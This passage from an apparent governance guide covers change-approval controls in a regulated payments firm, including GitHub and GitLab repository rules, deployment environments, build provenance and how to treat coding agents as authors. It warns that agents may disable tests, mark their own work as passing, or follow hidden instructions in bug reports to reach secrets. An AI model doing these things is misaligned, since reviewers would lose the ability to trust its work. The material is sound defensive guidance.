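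A year without a rejection is harder to explain away, and a firm in that position should ask what its board altered. If the board only moved a few dates, it is a scheduling meeting, which may still be worth having but shouldn't count as a judgement on the code. The board would still provide a witness to each change, but so does Martin's approval.

The failure rate of major changes is also weak evidence against boards. Firms call a change major because they expect it to be dangerous. Replacing Pellam's ledger database would be risky whoever approved it. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the higher rate on complexity and on major changes being hard to break into smaller pieces.

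A rough calculation shows that size alone could make larger changes more likely to cause incidents. If each ordinary change had a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, and the chances were independent, a bundle of three would have a 4.7% chance of causing at least one. Major changes had a lower incident rate than that, although many must be far larger than three ordinary changes. The extra scrutiny may have helped, or larger changes may get more testing. The FCA's figures don't show how many major changes would have failed without a board.

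### Emergency changes

Emergency changes are those that a firm releases through a shortened procedure to restore service or stop harm. They made up 3 to 5% of all changes, though some firms classified almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. Firms with more old infrastructure were more likely to make emergency changes and to have them go wrong.

The average incident rate of 1.5% for emergency changes is surprising, because firms rush some of the usual checks. It also conflicts with a common argument against boards. Fenton (2025), in *Compliance through Continuous Delivery*, a report for Octopus Deploy, argues that slow approval forces firms to keep an expedited route with fewer checks, and that most production problems come from changes that take it. At a rate of 1.5%, the 33,000 emergency changes in the FCA's sample account for about 500 of the nearly 14,000 incidents caused by changes.

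The low incident rate among lightly checked emergency changes does not show that fewer checks make changes safer. The FCA suggests that staff may be especially alert during an emergency, or that a failed repair may not be recorded as a new incident because one is already open. Anyone who accepts these explanations should be as willing to look for explanations of the high rate among heavily checked changes.

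### Evidence for each side

Other parts of the FCA review support the DevOps position. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had better results than those with long release cycles. Firms that made more use of agile methods, which deliver work in small increments, had fewer incidents. Of the firms that released at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated deployment.

Supporters of formal governance can point to the same review. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA said its sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The FCA also complained that firms relied heavily on manual testing and peer review, "both of which are prone to human error", which weakens the case for replacing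 a board with peer review.

These are also correlations, and they come from only 23 firms. Firms may keep their governance for years because their results are good, since a firm with a string of outages is likely to reorganise. Firms that release often also tend to have newer systems. Even so, frequent small releases are the best-supported recommendation in the dispute, because they have a plausible mechanism and the evidence for them appears in both the surveys and the regulator's records. They don't require abolishing governance, and both were associated with success in the same group of firms.

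### Peer review plus an automated pipeline

As a compromise, DevOps advocates would keep review by a second person but drop the approval board's meeting. Stelligent, a cloud consultancy, quotes the two conditions that Forsgren and colleagues set for separation of duties: someone other than the author reviews each change, and changes reach production only through a fully automated process. DORA suggests adding automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

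The first condition leaves a loophole by allowing review "either before or immediately following" the author's commit. If a pipeline deploys every commit immediately, a change may already be in production when someone reviews it. That would conflict with the PCI DSS rule that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Pellam avoids the problem by requiring Martin's approval before the merge, using the repository settings covered in the next section.

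The most detailed early version of the compromise is IT Revolution's *DevOps Audit Defense Toolkit*, a free 22-page guide to explaining DevOps controls to auditors. A co-author, writing for the consultancy Excella, said that firms adopting DevOps often got "tripped up by audits" and had no really good answer until then. The toolkit describes controls at a fictional company, and O'Reilly's *Compliance as code* sets them out in detail.

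At Pellam, the toolkit would work roughly like this. Ines opens a ticket for the yen fix, and the system updates it at every later step. A colleague reviews the code before it is merged into the main copy, and a payments expert also reviews it because refunds are high-risk. Software then scans the code for common mistakes and security flaws, and a serious finding stops the process. The pipeline runs the tests, deploys the fix to a test environment and then to staging, and finally releases it. Changes to servers and other infrastructure go through the same steps.

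The board never sees the yen fix, because the toolkit treats most small changes as standard changes, which management has approved in advance as a class. A board might instead meet to approve a change to the rules, such as no longer requiring the payments expert. Its members would then spend their two hours on one decision that affects thousands of changes, which is a much better use of senior people's time than spending 29 seconds on each change. DORA also suggests that the board help teams coordinate and settle business questions, such as whether an early launch is worth the risk.

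Larger features reach production in small pieces behind a switch that is off by default. Developers, operations staff and compliance staff agree on when to turn it on. This partly addresses the finance team's worry about month-end, because the code can be in place for days before it affects the accounts. The switch doesn't help with changes that take effect at once, such as moving a database.

The toolkit also includes safeguards against people bypassing the process. Developers have read-only access to production for investigating problems. Operations managers review the production access logs every week, and software monitors for changes made outside the pipeline. Managers also periodically check that reviewers aren't approving changes without reading them.

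Where possible, the system assigns reviewers at random to prevent collusion. If Ines had one accomplice among the other 19 engineers at Pellam, she would have about a 5% chance of drawing that person. She could improve her odds by withdrawing and resubmitting the change, so Pellam would need to watch for repeated attempts.

A different group of practitioners made much the same offer in IT Revolution's *Dear Auditor* (2018), a "love letter" in which they apologised for leaving auditors behind. They promised version control, peer review, a secure pipeline, restricted production access and monitoring for unauthorised changes. Kapadia, Kim and Mangot had already argued in *An Unlikely Union* (2015) that DevOps could work in companies subject to card-payment rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

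These sources are less independent than they look. Gene Kim co-wrote the 2018 book, the toolkit and *An Unlikely Union*, and founded IT Revolution, which published all three. Their advice may still be right, but their agreement shouldn't count as separate confirmation, which makes the regulator's records more valuable.

### What the compromise gives up

A firm that abolishes its approval board mainly loses the view across teams. Martin can judge the code but not whether tonight is a bad night to release it. DORA recommends keeping the board for coordination, which concedes that the board was doing something useful. Without the board or a substitute, such as a shared calendar that blocks releases during month-end, the firm will eventually release a change at a bad time.

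The firm also gives up some independence in the review and has to rely on the reviewer's skill. In Capital One's *Governance in a DevOps Environment*, a director at the bank says the reviewer must understand the languages involved, what the application does and what the change will affect. That is hard to reconcile with choosing reviewers at random. If Ines is one of only four people at Pellam who understand refunds, three others can review her change, and a single accomplice among them would have a one-in-three chance of being picked.

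The number of products Capital One deployed several times a day rose from about 20 in 2016 to hundreds in 2017, after it identified its pipelines and kept their code under source control. But the director warns that automation alone cannot control the risk, and quotes a colleague, Topo Pal, as saying, "I can find a hole in every pipeline." A developer who found a hole under the older arrangement might still have needed an operations colleague to install the change, but with full automation the developer may be able to send it straight to production.

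Auditors were also uneasy about DevOps. The audit firm Schellman noted that DevOps often lets developers into production to fix problems, which makes separation of duties harder to test. KPMG observed in 2020 that separating tasks by team tends to clash with DevOps, and that poor documentation leaves people unsure of their responsibilities. In principle, the toolkit addresses both objections through read-only access and a ticket for every change. O'Reilly admits that it demands "a lot of discipline and maturity" and may be too much for some organisations at first. Dave Farley, who helped develop the idea of automated delivery pipelines, told O'Reilly that regulators at several finance firms were wary at first but enthusiastic once they understood it. Farley is not a neutral source, though a pipeline does record far more than meeting minutes do.

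The toolkit's greatest weakness now is its reliance on two assumptions that were reasonable in 2014, that a person wrote each change and that a colleague would have time to read it. Coding agents undermine both. If Pellam had dropped its board and Martin began approving changes unread, nobody else would check them. An internal auditor commenting on IT Revolution's page calls the toolkit dated but still relevant, and says he is looking forward to a version that addresses AI.

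Bringing back a board for every change would not solve this problem, because its members would have even less time per change than Martin. Stelligent says some teams use a narrower measure and release a potentially destructive change only when two people are present, for example one from technology and one from the business. Requiring two people would be sensible for deleting a customer database, though absurd for a change like the yen fix.

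### Approvals in regulated firms now

In a survey by Redgate, which sells database tools, 38% of respondents still needed a board's approval to deploy database changes, as did 46% of those in financial services. Redgate found longer lead times where boards were used, but no evidence of fewer defects.

LaunchDarkly's *Release Assurance*, which wasn't limited to one industry, found a fairly even split. Every change to production code needed manual approval at 12% of respondents' organisations, and most changes did at another 37%. At 40%, only some high-risk changes needed it, and at 10% no changes did. LaunchDarkly sells tools for controlling releases, so it too has an interest in the subject.

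Fenton's 2025 survey covered 50 respondents, all in finance. He gave each organisation a delivery score out of 100, based on how often it deployed and how quickly a change reached production. For example, daily deployment with a lead time under a day scored 75, and weekly deployment with a lead time under a week scored 38. Organisations with one manual approval had a median score three times as high as those with six.

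Organisations with approval committees drawn from several departments did worst, whichever other approvers they had. In *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals*, a summary of the same survey, Fleming reports that they scored about 40 to 60% lower than organisations with complicated approval chains but no committee, a gap she attributes to scheduling. She also reports that 65% of organisations recorded approvals in their pipeline tools and 43% in service management or compliance platforms, with some using both.

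The score doesn't measure failure, so a bank can use these results to estimate how much time its committee takes, but not to decide whether the committee prevents enough failures to justify that time. There were also just fifty responses, so each type of approval chain has only a handful.

Even so, the highest median score, 68.8, belonged to organisations where a change went from the team to its direct manager and then to other departments, which complicates the usual DevOps advice. Where changes stopped at the manager, the median was 56.2. Scores varied more when other departments took part, and with so few firms the order could easily be chance, but the result suggests that other departments need not slow a change down if they don't have to wait for a meeting. If Pellam wants its finance team to have a say over refund changes, somebody in finance could approve them in the same system that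 Martin uses, on the day Ines submits them.

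## Setting up the repository and the pipeline

Peer review can replace an approval board only if nobody can merge or deploy without it. That depends on settings, and some of the defaults let changes bypass the reviewer. Suppose Pellam keeps its repository on GitHub and runs its pipeline on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

GitHub can protect a branch (a line of development, such as the main copy of the code) with either the older branch protection rules or the newer rulesets. Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Several rulesets can apply at once, and GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) recommends them, so Pellam should start with a ruleset for its main branch.

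### What a merge should require

The ruleset should require a pull request for every change to the main branch. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, that setting alone only requires a pull request to exist, so Pellam must also set the number of required approvals to at least one. Authors can't approve their own pull requests, and only approvals from accounts with write access count. Without a required approval, Ines, or someone who stole her login, could merge a change that nobody else had seen.

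The next setting dismisses an approval if new commits (saved sets of edits) alter what the reviewer approved. Without it, Ines could add a line to the yen fix after Martin approved it, then merge the change under his approval. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns of attackers who add dangerous code just before a merge. A last-minute correction can put an honest mistake on the main branch in the same way.

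Dismissing old approvals doesn't by itself stop Martin from pushing a commit to Ines's pull request and then approving it. He isn't the author, and his approval is newer than his commit, so it counts even if nobody else has read his changes. Pellam should require someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. GitHub presents this rule as a compromise for teams that don't want to dismiss every old approval, and says dismissal is safer against hijacking. Pellam can use both. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* requires both for the agency's repositories.

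A coding agent might reopen that gap. If someone mentions Copilot, GitHub's own agent, on a pull request, it can push to that branch. Martin could add his lines, ask Copilot to correct a typo, and then approve the pull request. The latest push would be Copilot's rather than his. GitHub prevents the person who asked Copilot to create a pull request from approving it, but that protection may not cover someone who asked for a later edit. Pellam should test this case before relying on the rule.

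Reviewers' objections need protection too. If Martin requests changes, GitHub blocks the merge until he approves. But by default anyone with write access can dismiss his review, so Ines could dismiss it and ask a more lenient colleague to review the change. Since July 2026, rulesets have let a firm name the people, teams and apps that may dismiss reviews.

Code owners are people or teams whose approval a change needs if it affects particular files. Pellam would list them in a file called CODEOWNERS:

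```
/refunds/    @pellam/payments
/.github/    @pellam/platform
```

Without code owners, any engineer could approve a change to refunds, including one who has never worked with a currency without decimal places. The second line covers the folder that contains the pipeline's definitions and, in Pellam's case, the CODEOWNERS file itself. Approval from any one owner is enough, so adding the finance team to the first line would let finance approve a change without the payments team. To require approval from both teams, Pellam would use a separate rule that can require approvals from up to 15 teams, depending on which files changed.

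The next setting requires tests to pass before a merge. Without it, Ines could merge the yen fix while the test against the official currency list was failing or unfinished. GitHub accepts a skipped test as well as a successful one, so an engineer can disable a test without causing a failure by changing the conditions under which it runs. Any account with write access can also report a test's result, so an agent with that access could mark its own work as passing. Pellam can prevent that by accepting results only from the app that runs its tests.

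An agent can also weaken a test without faking its result. The AWS guide *Balancing speed and safety* warns that an agent may disable an unreliable test while fixing a bug. Reviewers should look at changed tests first in an agent's pull request, because the other checks depend on them.

GitHub's strict version of required tests makes each pull request include the latest main branch before it merges. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. But Pellam merges 250 changes a week, about one every ten minutes of the working day, so engineers would have to keep updating their pull requests. A merge queue avoids this by testing each change with the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it in the queue.

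The ruleset should also block deletion of the main branch and force pushes, which rewrite a branch's history. GitHub blocks both by default. Without these blocks, an engineer could remove reviewed commits or erase evidence of a bad one.

Nobody should be able to bypass the rules. GitHub's older rules exempt administrators unless the firm selects "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". A ruleset has a bypass list instead, and Pellam should leave it empty. If a bot needs an exception, Pellam can make one in a second ruleset. In an example from GitHub (2023), one ruleset lets a bot skip tests, while another with no exceptions still requires a pull request and blocks force pushes.

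UKHSA makes most of these settings mandatory but leaves code owners optional, which may be reasonable for an organisation with many small repositories. Pellam should require code owners at least for refunds and the pipeline, where a general reviewer could easily miss a serious fault.

Other platforms have similar rules under different names. GitLab calls pull requests "merge requests", and UKHSA allows only people with the Maintainer role to merge them. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, warned that some administrator roles on Microsoft's Azure DevOps can deploy outside the normal workflow. It advises auditors to check that developers don't administer "agent pools", which are groups of machines that run pipeline jobs, not groups of AI agents.

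### What SLSA requires of the two people

SLSA's rules on review have become more specific since the early draft. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a Source Track with four levels for how an organisation manages its code. At the highest level, SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change before it is merged into a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

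SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer can't be one of the two trusted people. The requirement applies to the final version of the change, so Pellam needs to dismiss old approvals. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, except in well-understood automatic merges. If Pellam copied the yen fix to an older version of its software, the copy would normally need its own review.

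Ines and Martin meet the requirement when she uploads the fix and he reviews it. If an agent uploads the fix from its own account, Martin is the only trusted person involved, and Pellam needs another human reviewer. Requiring one approval in GitHub wouldn't enforce that second review. Requiring two approvals for every change would, but it would raise Pellam's load from 250 reviews a week to 500, or five per engineer per working day.

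SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" such as Dependabot, which updates outdated software components. The robot must work in "explicitly defined contexts", and no one person may be able to influence its identity or its own code. Ines can tell a coding agent to write almost anything, which is hard to reconcile with an explicitly defined context, though a vendor could argue that the agent qualifies because she can't change its software. Pellam might reasonably exempt a bot that only updates version numbers, but not a general coding agent.

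### Rules for deployment

A deployment rule is necessary even if the main branch is perfectly protected. GitHub Actions runs workflow files stored in the repository, so Ines can edit a workflow on her own branch and run it there before anyone reviews it. If Pellam keeps its production password as an ordinary repository secret, her workflow can read the password and deploy her branch without merging it.

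Pellam should instead create a production environment, which in GitHub is a set of conditions and secrets attached to a deployment target. The most important condition is that only the main branch can deploy. The "Protected branches only" option in GitHub's *Deployments and environments* lets every branch deploy if the repository has no branch protection rules. Naming the main branch is safer, especially for a firm that uses rulesets instead of the older rules.

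The environment can also require a person to approve each deployment. A firm can list up to six people or teams, and one approval is enough. The job can't read the environment's secrets until someone approves. Approvers only need read access to the repository, so Pellam could list a finance manager who never edits code.

Before October 2023, an approver could approve a deployment they had started, according to GitHub's *Actions* (2023). GitHub now has a setting that prevents this, but it checks who started the deployment, not who wrote the code. If Martin merges Ines's change and the merge starts the deployment, Ines could approve the release of her own work. Pellam can avoid this by listing only approvers who don't write code.

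It is less clear that every deployment should have its own approval. AWS recommends one approval after the security scans and another before production, but also warns that people who have to approve everything start approving by reflex. At Pellam, approving each of 250 changes a second time would probably become a reflex within days. Where a colleague has already approved the merge and only the main branch can deploy, a second approval adds little protection.

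Pellam has another reason to use deployment approvals, because PCI DSS requires management approval after manual code review. If Pellam released four times a day, a manager would approve 20 releases a week instead of 250 changes. Each release would contain 12 or 13 changes, so engineers would have more changes to check when something broke.

Administrators can bypass these rules by default. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a button that starts all waiting jobs after the administrator enters a comment. Pellam should disable this bypass. Otherwise, one administrator could release a change the manager had not approved.

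For private repositories, GitHub offers required deployment approvals only on its Enterprise plan. A smaller firm on the Team plan can still limit deployment to the main branch, which addresses the more dangerous problem.

### A deployment identity with short-lived credentials

The deployment identity still has to authenticate to the cloud provider. A stored password works, but anyone who copies it can use it until somebody changes it. The agent at PocketOS found a token of this kind on a user's machine.

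Pellam can avoid storing a cloud credential by using OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. When a deployment job starts, GitHub signs a statement identifying the job's repository and environment. If the signature is valid and the statement matches Pellam's rule, the cloud provider issues a credential. It typically expires in about an hour, so a thief who found it the next day couldn't use it.

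Pellam has to write that rule narrowly. If it accepts any job from Pellam's repository, a job on Ines's branch can get the credential, and the credential's short lifetime doesn't help because she needs it for only a minute. The rule should accept only jobs in the production environment, which GitHub already limits to the main branch. The deployment identity should have permission only to deploy the payments service, so that a faulty job can't delete the backups.

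The machine that runs the job can also expose production credentials. GitHub's hosted machines start fresh for each job, but a firm's own machines may not. If Pellam tested pull requests and deployed to production on the same long-lived server, code from an unreviewed pull request could leave behind a program to capture the next production credential used there.

### Proof that the build came from reviewed code

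Review covers source code, but the pipeline deploys a build, the packaged program made from that code. Anyone who can write to Pellam's build storage could replace a build after Martin's review. An engineer could also make a build on a laptop from unreviewed code.

Build provenance addresses both problems. SLSA, as quoted by the software supply chain vendor FOSSA, defines it as metadata about how software was built, including the process, source and dependencies. SLSA's first build level requires this record to exist, and the second requires a hosted build service to authenticate it, so Ines can't just write a convincing record herself.

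Here is how Pellam would use it for the yen fix:

1. After the merge, the pipeline builds the software from one specific commit on the main branch.
2. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the build.
3. The build service signs a record that links the hash to the commit, the repository and the workflow.
4. Before deployment, the pipeline calculates the hash again and checks it against the signed record. It also checks that the commit is on the main branch and that the expected workflow made the build.

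If someone has swapped the build, its hash won't match the one in its record, and deployment stops. A build made on a laptop is also rejected because it has no acceptable signature. Without this check, the pipeline would deploy a build whether or not its record was valid, and the records would only help investigators.

Even flawless build provenance doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the commit. If an administrator switches off required approvals at 2:00 and restores them at 2:20, a change can be merged into the main branch at 2:10 without review and still have valid provenance. SLSA's Source Track addresses this by requiring evidence that controls were enforced continuously, and the record of continuity restarts after any lapse.

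At the higher levels of that track, the system that hosts the code must issue signed records of which rules applied to each version. If Pellam doesn't have such records, its deployment job can look up on GitHub which pull request produced the commit and who approved it. The job should reject any commit that a second person hasn't approved. This check is weaker than a signed record made at the time of the merge, but it would block the change from 2:10.

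### Why the pipeline and the rules need the strictest protection

A bad edit to the refund code can send out wrong refunds, but one to the deployment workflow affects every later change. It can make the workflow skip the tests, ignore the provenance check or send the production credential to a stranger. Such an edit might be only one line long and look unremarkable next to the yen fix.

The pipeline's built-in token lets a workflow act on the repository. GitHub notes that anyone with write access can increase the token's permissions by editing the workflow file, so a restrictive default mainly protects against accidents. The platform team guards against a dishonest engineer by reviewing workflows before they are merged into the main branch, and the environment rules provide protection before that review.

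Workflows also use prewritten components from other people, which GitHub calls actions. A workflow can refer to an action by a version label, but whoever controls the action may be able to move that label to different code. A stranger could then change Pellam's pipeline without touching its repository. To prevent this, GitHub can require workflows to refer to actions by a full commit identifier, which always points to the same code.

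Files that instruct coding agents should have the same protection. GitHub advises firms to assign a code owner to the configuration files for Copilot and its external tools. If an engineer added "skip the currency test when it fails" to those instructions unnoticed, it would influence every later task.

An administrator with no right to bypass a rule may still be able to edit the rule, merge a change, and then restore the rule. Pellam can prevent this by setting its basic rules above the repository level. GitHub says that on its Enterprise plan, rules set for the whole enterprise apply everywhere, and rules at lower levels can add to them but not override them. If Pellam set the approval rule for the whole enterprise, an administrator of the payments repository couldn't remove it.

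Somebody still controls the higher level, so Pellam should give that power to two or three people, have them use separate accounts for it, and keep those accounts off any machine where an agent runs. GitHub's audit log records when someone bypasses or changes the rules. Alerts from it should go to someone who can't make those changes, such as the head of finance or an outside security firm.

### When automation may approve or run

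Workflows can sometimes approve pull requests, so Ines could write one that approves her own change through the pipeline's account, and then merge the change. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting to block such approvals but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows (GitHub, 2022). OpenSSF's *actions_can_approve_pull_requests* rates the permission as a high-severity misconfiguration.

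New repositories in personal accounts no longer let workflows approve pull requests by default, but an organisation's new repositories inherit the organisation's setting. An older firm could therefore still have the permission on without anyone having chosen it. Pellam should turn it off for the whole organisation. Since May 2022, the same setting has also controlled whether workflows can open pull requests (GitHub, 2022). Once it is off, any workflow that proposes routine updates will need its own account.

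This setting covers only the pipeline's built-in token, so a workflow with a different credential could still approve pull requests. A separate setting, off by default, lets an approval from Copilot count towards the number required (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

Another setting controls whether an agent's workflows run before a person has looked at them. By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so when it pushes code, no workflow runs until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". Until then, the agent and its requester can't find out whether the tests pass, which can be irritating. In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators remove this step (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*).

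Tests are a risk because running one executes the code in it. Copilot can't read Pellam's pipeline secrets while it is writing code, but a workflow that runs that code might have access to them. GitHub warns that unreviewed code run in a workflow could gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. An attacker could get the agent to write such code by hiding instructions in a bug report.

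Pellam should keep the human approval step until its test workflows have a read-only token and no valuable secrets. Removing the step is reasonable after that, because a person who clicks the button many times a day won't inspect much. Pellam should still keep it for pull requests that change the workflows themselves, if it can separate them. The setting doesn't stop an agent that pushes from Ines's account, because GitHub treats the push as an ordinary engineer's and runs the workflows at once.

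GitHub is adding broader controls over who and what can start a workflow. In an example from GitHub (2026), only maintainers could start a deployment by hand, even if other engineers had write access. These controls are in public preview, so Pellam can try them but shouldn't yet depend on them alone.

### Who can do what at Pellam

A permission table makes it easier to see whether the settings work together. Suppose Pellam starts by requiring one approval and allowing a few common conveniences. Its production password is a repository secret, agents use the engineers' logins, and the AI reviewer can edit code. The pipeline can write directly to the main branch to record version numbers, and administrators can bypass every rule.

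| Who | Write | Approve | Merge | Alter the pipeline | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Others' changes | After one approval | Yes, on a side branch | Yes, from any branch |
| Coding agent | Yes, as the developer | Others' changes, as the developer | After one approval | Yes, on a side branch | Yes, from any branch |
| AI reviewer | Yes | Yes | After one approval | No | By merging |
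| Deployment identity, with the pipeline's token | Yes, directly to the main branch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Administrator | Yes | Others' changes | Without approval | Yes | Yes |

Every actor in the table can complete a change alone. The developer can do it by editing a workflow on a side branch and using the production password. Restricting the production environment to the main branch, and storing the password in that environment, prevents workflows on side branches from using the password.

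The coding agent has the same route, but that fix isn't enough because an agent with Ines's login could still approve Martin's changes in her name. Pellam should give each agent its own account, with permission to push only to its own branches, and run it where it can't find anybody's login. Copilot's hosted agent already works roughly this way. It can't approve or merge changes, and GitHub normally confines it to one new branch.

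The AI reviewer can push a commit to Ines's open pull request, approve the result and merge it. The latest-push rule blocks that particular sequence, but removing the reviewer's write access is a better fix because a system that comments on code doesn't need to change it. Its approvals shouldn't count unless Pellam deliberately decides that they should.

The pipeline can put code on the main branch and deploy it with no one involved. If Pellam stores version numbers with each build instead of writing them to the repository, it can remove the pipeline's write access. The administrator needs the corrections from the previous part, including an empty bypass list and a separate account for changing settings.

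| Who | Write | Approve | Merge | Alter the pipeline | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Others' changes | After a colleague approves | With the platform team's approval | No |
| Coding agent | On its own branches | No | No | Can only propose changes | No |
| AI reviewer | No | Comments only | No | No | No |
| Deployment identity, with the pipeline's token | No | No | No | No | Yes, from the main branch |
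| Administrator, on a separate account | No, by policy | No, by policy | No, by policy | Can change the rules, which triggers an alert | No, by policy |

The administrator's row is still imperfect. "By policy" means that GitHub won't necessarily prevent the action, since anyone who can change the rules can give themselves permission. Pellam could store its rules in a second repository and have an automated job apply them after two people approve. Administrators would then need their full powers only in an emergency, but would still have them. For this one row, Pellam has to depend partly on noticing misuse quickly.

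The permissions in two rows of the table can also combine. If an agent writes a change from its own account, Ines may be able to approve it from hers, even though she requested it. GitHub blocks this for Copilot, but it may treat another vendor's agent like any other colleague. The permission table alone doesn't determine whether the person who requested a change should count as an independent approver.

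### Harmless tests

Settings pages can be misleading, especially when several rules overlap, so Pellam should test its rules by trying to break them. It should run the tests on the real repository, since a copy may have different settings. Each test should use a change that would do no harm if it got through, such as a new line in a file that no program reads.

1. Ines pushes the line directly to the main branch. GitHub should refuse, usually with the message "Repository rule violations found".
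2. She opens a pull request and tries to merge it with no approval. She should fail.
3. Martin approves, and Ines adds a second line. His approval should disappear.
4. Martin pushes a line to Ines's pull request and approves it. The merge should remain blocked. He then repeats the test after asking Copilot for a small edit.
5. Ines changes a comment in a workflow file, and an engineer outside the platform team approves. GitHub should still demand an owner's approval.
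6. She adds a test that always fails, and then sets the same test to skip. The merge should fail in the first case. If it succeeds in the second, Pellam knows that it has to protect the conditions under which tests run.
7. A workflow tries to approve a pull request. GitHub should reject the approval.
8. On a side branch, Ines runs a job that names the production environment but only prints a word. GitHub should refuse to start it.
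9. An administrator attempts the second test, and then looks for the button that forces waiting deployments through. Neither should work.
10. An engineer offers the staging pipeline a build from a laptop. The provenance check should reject it, provided that staging uses the same check as production.

Pellam should also run the first eight tests from an agent's account, where they apply. If an agent can't perform a step, such as approving, the refusal is the correct result. Pellam should also have an agent on an engineer's laptop try to use that engineer's login, and if the agent succeeds, the permission table is wrong.

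The tests are worth repeating after any change to the rules or the GitHub plan, and whenever Pellam adds a new agent. Somebody should close the test pull requests afterwards and remove any test line that reached the main branch. If a line did get there, Pellam should look for real changes that took the same route before it fixes the setting that let it through.

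## Choosing human approvers for changes an agent wrote

Pellam's repository can now require approval from someone other than the author. That rule may offer very little protection when a coding agent wrote the change, because the person who instructed the agent might not count as the author and could then approve it. Pellam has to decide who counts as the author, and then find enough people with time to read the agents' changes.

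### Who is the author?

Suppose Ines asks an agent running on her laptop, under her own account, to fix the yen refunds. GitHub lists Ines as the author of the pull request and won't let her approve it, so a colleague has to. That is the right result, but Pellam gets it almost by accident, because letting agents use people's accounts would also let Martin's agent approve the change in his name.

If the agent has its own account, as the previous section recommended, the agent is the author of the change. Ines could then request a change, approve it and merge it alone unless Pellam adds a rule about requesters.

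An agent can also start work without a request. Pellam might have one that runs when refund errors pass a threshold, reads the logs and proposes a fix. Pellam should treat the person who set up the trigger and wrote the standing instructions as the requester.

Other people can steer such an agent too. If it works through new bug reports every night, Ines could file a report claiming that the refund limit shouldn't apply to one customer, then approve the agent's change in the morning. The approver therefore needs to be someone who neither set up the automation nor supplied the material it acted on. If Pellam can't tell who supplied that material, two approvals are safer than one.

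| How the agent started | Author on GitHub | Who might wrongly approve | Pellam's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines asked, and it used her account | Ines | An agent using a colleague's account | A colleague approves from a login that no agent can use |
| Ines asked, and it used its own account | The agent | Ines | A colleague approves, and Ines's approval doesn't count |
| A schedule or an alert started it | The agent | Whoever set it up or wrote the report it acted on | A code owner with no part in either approves |

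### GitHub's rule for Copilot

GitHub handles the second case for its own agent by requiring another reviewer to approve before the merge. *Review output from Copilot* tells the person who requested the work that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number".

Under a fuller wording of the rule, the requester can still approve the pull request, but GitHub doesn't count that approval toward the required number. Ines should approve it once she has read the change. Her approval could serve as the second human review that SLSA's highest source level requires. GitHub would enforce only Martin's approval, though, so Pellam would have to check for hers itself.

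The Copilot rule depends on knowing who requested the change. People usually give Copilot its tasks on GitHub, which can record the requester. But an agent from another vendor, or one that Pellam built, may appear on GitHub as an ordinary bot account, and Ines may have given it the task in a chat program. If she then approves the bot's pull request, GitHub has no record that she also requested the change. Pellam shouldn't assume that a rule GitHub describes for Copilot covers any other account.

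Pellam can find out with another harmless test. Ines asks the bot to add a line to a file that no program reads, approves the pull request herself and tries to merge it. If the merge succeeds, Pellam needs its own rule. The tool that starts the agents could store each requester's name, and a required check could block the merge until somebody else has approved. The check should get the name from that tool rather than from the pull request description, which Ines or the agent could edit.

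Requiring two approvals for every change would be simpler, since at least one would have to come from someone other than Ines, but it would double Pellam's reviewing.

### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab links each agent to a person more directly, through a mechanism called composite identity (GitLab, January 2025). When Ines starts an agent, GitLab issues a token that belongs to the agent's machine account but also contains her user number. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the agent can reach only what both Ines and the machine account can reach. If Ines has the Maintainer role and the machine account has the weaker Developer role, the agent gets the Developer's permissions.

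GitLab then names Ines as the author of the merge request, even though the agent opened it. By default, GitLab stops authors from approving their own merge requests. If GitLab named the machine account as the author, Ines could get around that block by approving the agent's work, according to *Composite Identity*, GitLab's guide for its own programmers.

Git, the system that stores the code's history, records an author and a committer for every commit. When Ines's agent pushes a commit, GitLab lists the agent as the author and Ines as the committer. The history therefore shows that an agent generated the code and whose agent it was.

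An optional GitLab setting stops committers from approving changes that include their commits. It would help with a gap that Pellam has to test for on GitHub, where Martin adds lines to Ines's change, asks Copilot to correct a typo and then approves. On GitLab, the agent's correction would carry Martin's name as committer, so the setting would exclude him. However, when GitLab signs some commits made through its website or API, it may replace the committer with its own identity and then has to rely on the author's email address. A firm that depends on the setting should test those commits too.

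Composite identity doesn't cover GitLab's chat assistant, either on its website or in a code editor. It also doesn't cover scheduled automations, which run under a machine account with no person attached. The machine account is both author and committer of an automation's changes, so the firm still has to decide who may approve them. GitLab also lets a firm name machine accounts that can skip approval policies, according to GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*. This exemption may suit a tool that updates version numbers, but no coding agent should have it.

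GitLab defends its choice of author by arguing that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system to write code "is equivalent to writing the code yourself". It adds that under frameworks such as SOC 2 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, people typically can't approve their own code for production. That overstates what those two require, but a firm still has good reasons to adopt GitLab's principle as its own policy.

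### Should the requester count as an independent reviewer?

One argument for counting Ines is that she didn't write the code. She reads the agent's pull request for the first time, as Martin would, and she knows better than he does what it should do. Firms have long accepted a similar arrangement between people. If a senior engineer asks a junior one to fix the refunds and then reviews the work, most firms would call that peer review. Counting Ines would also save time, because one person would need to read each change instead of two.

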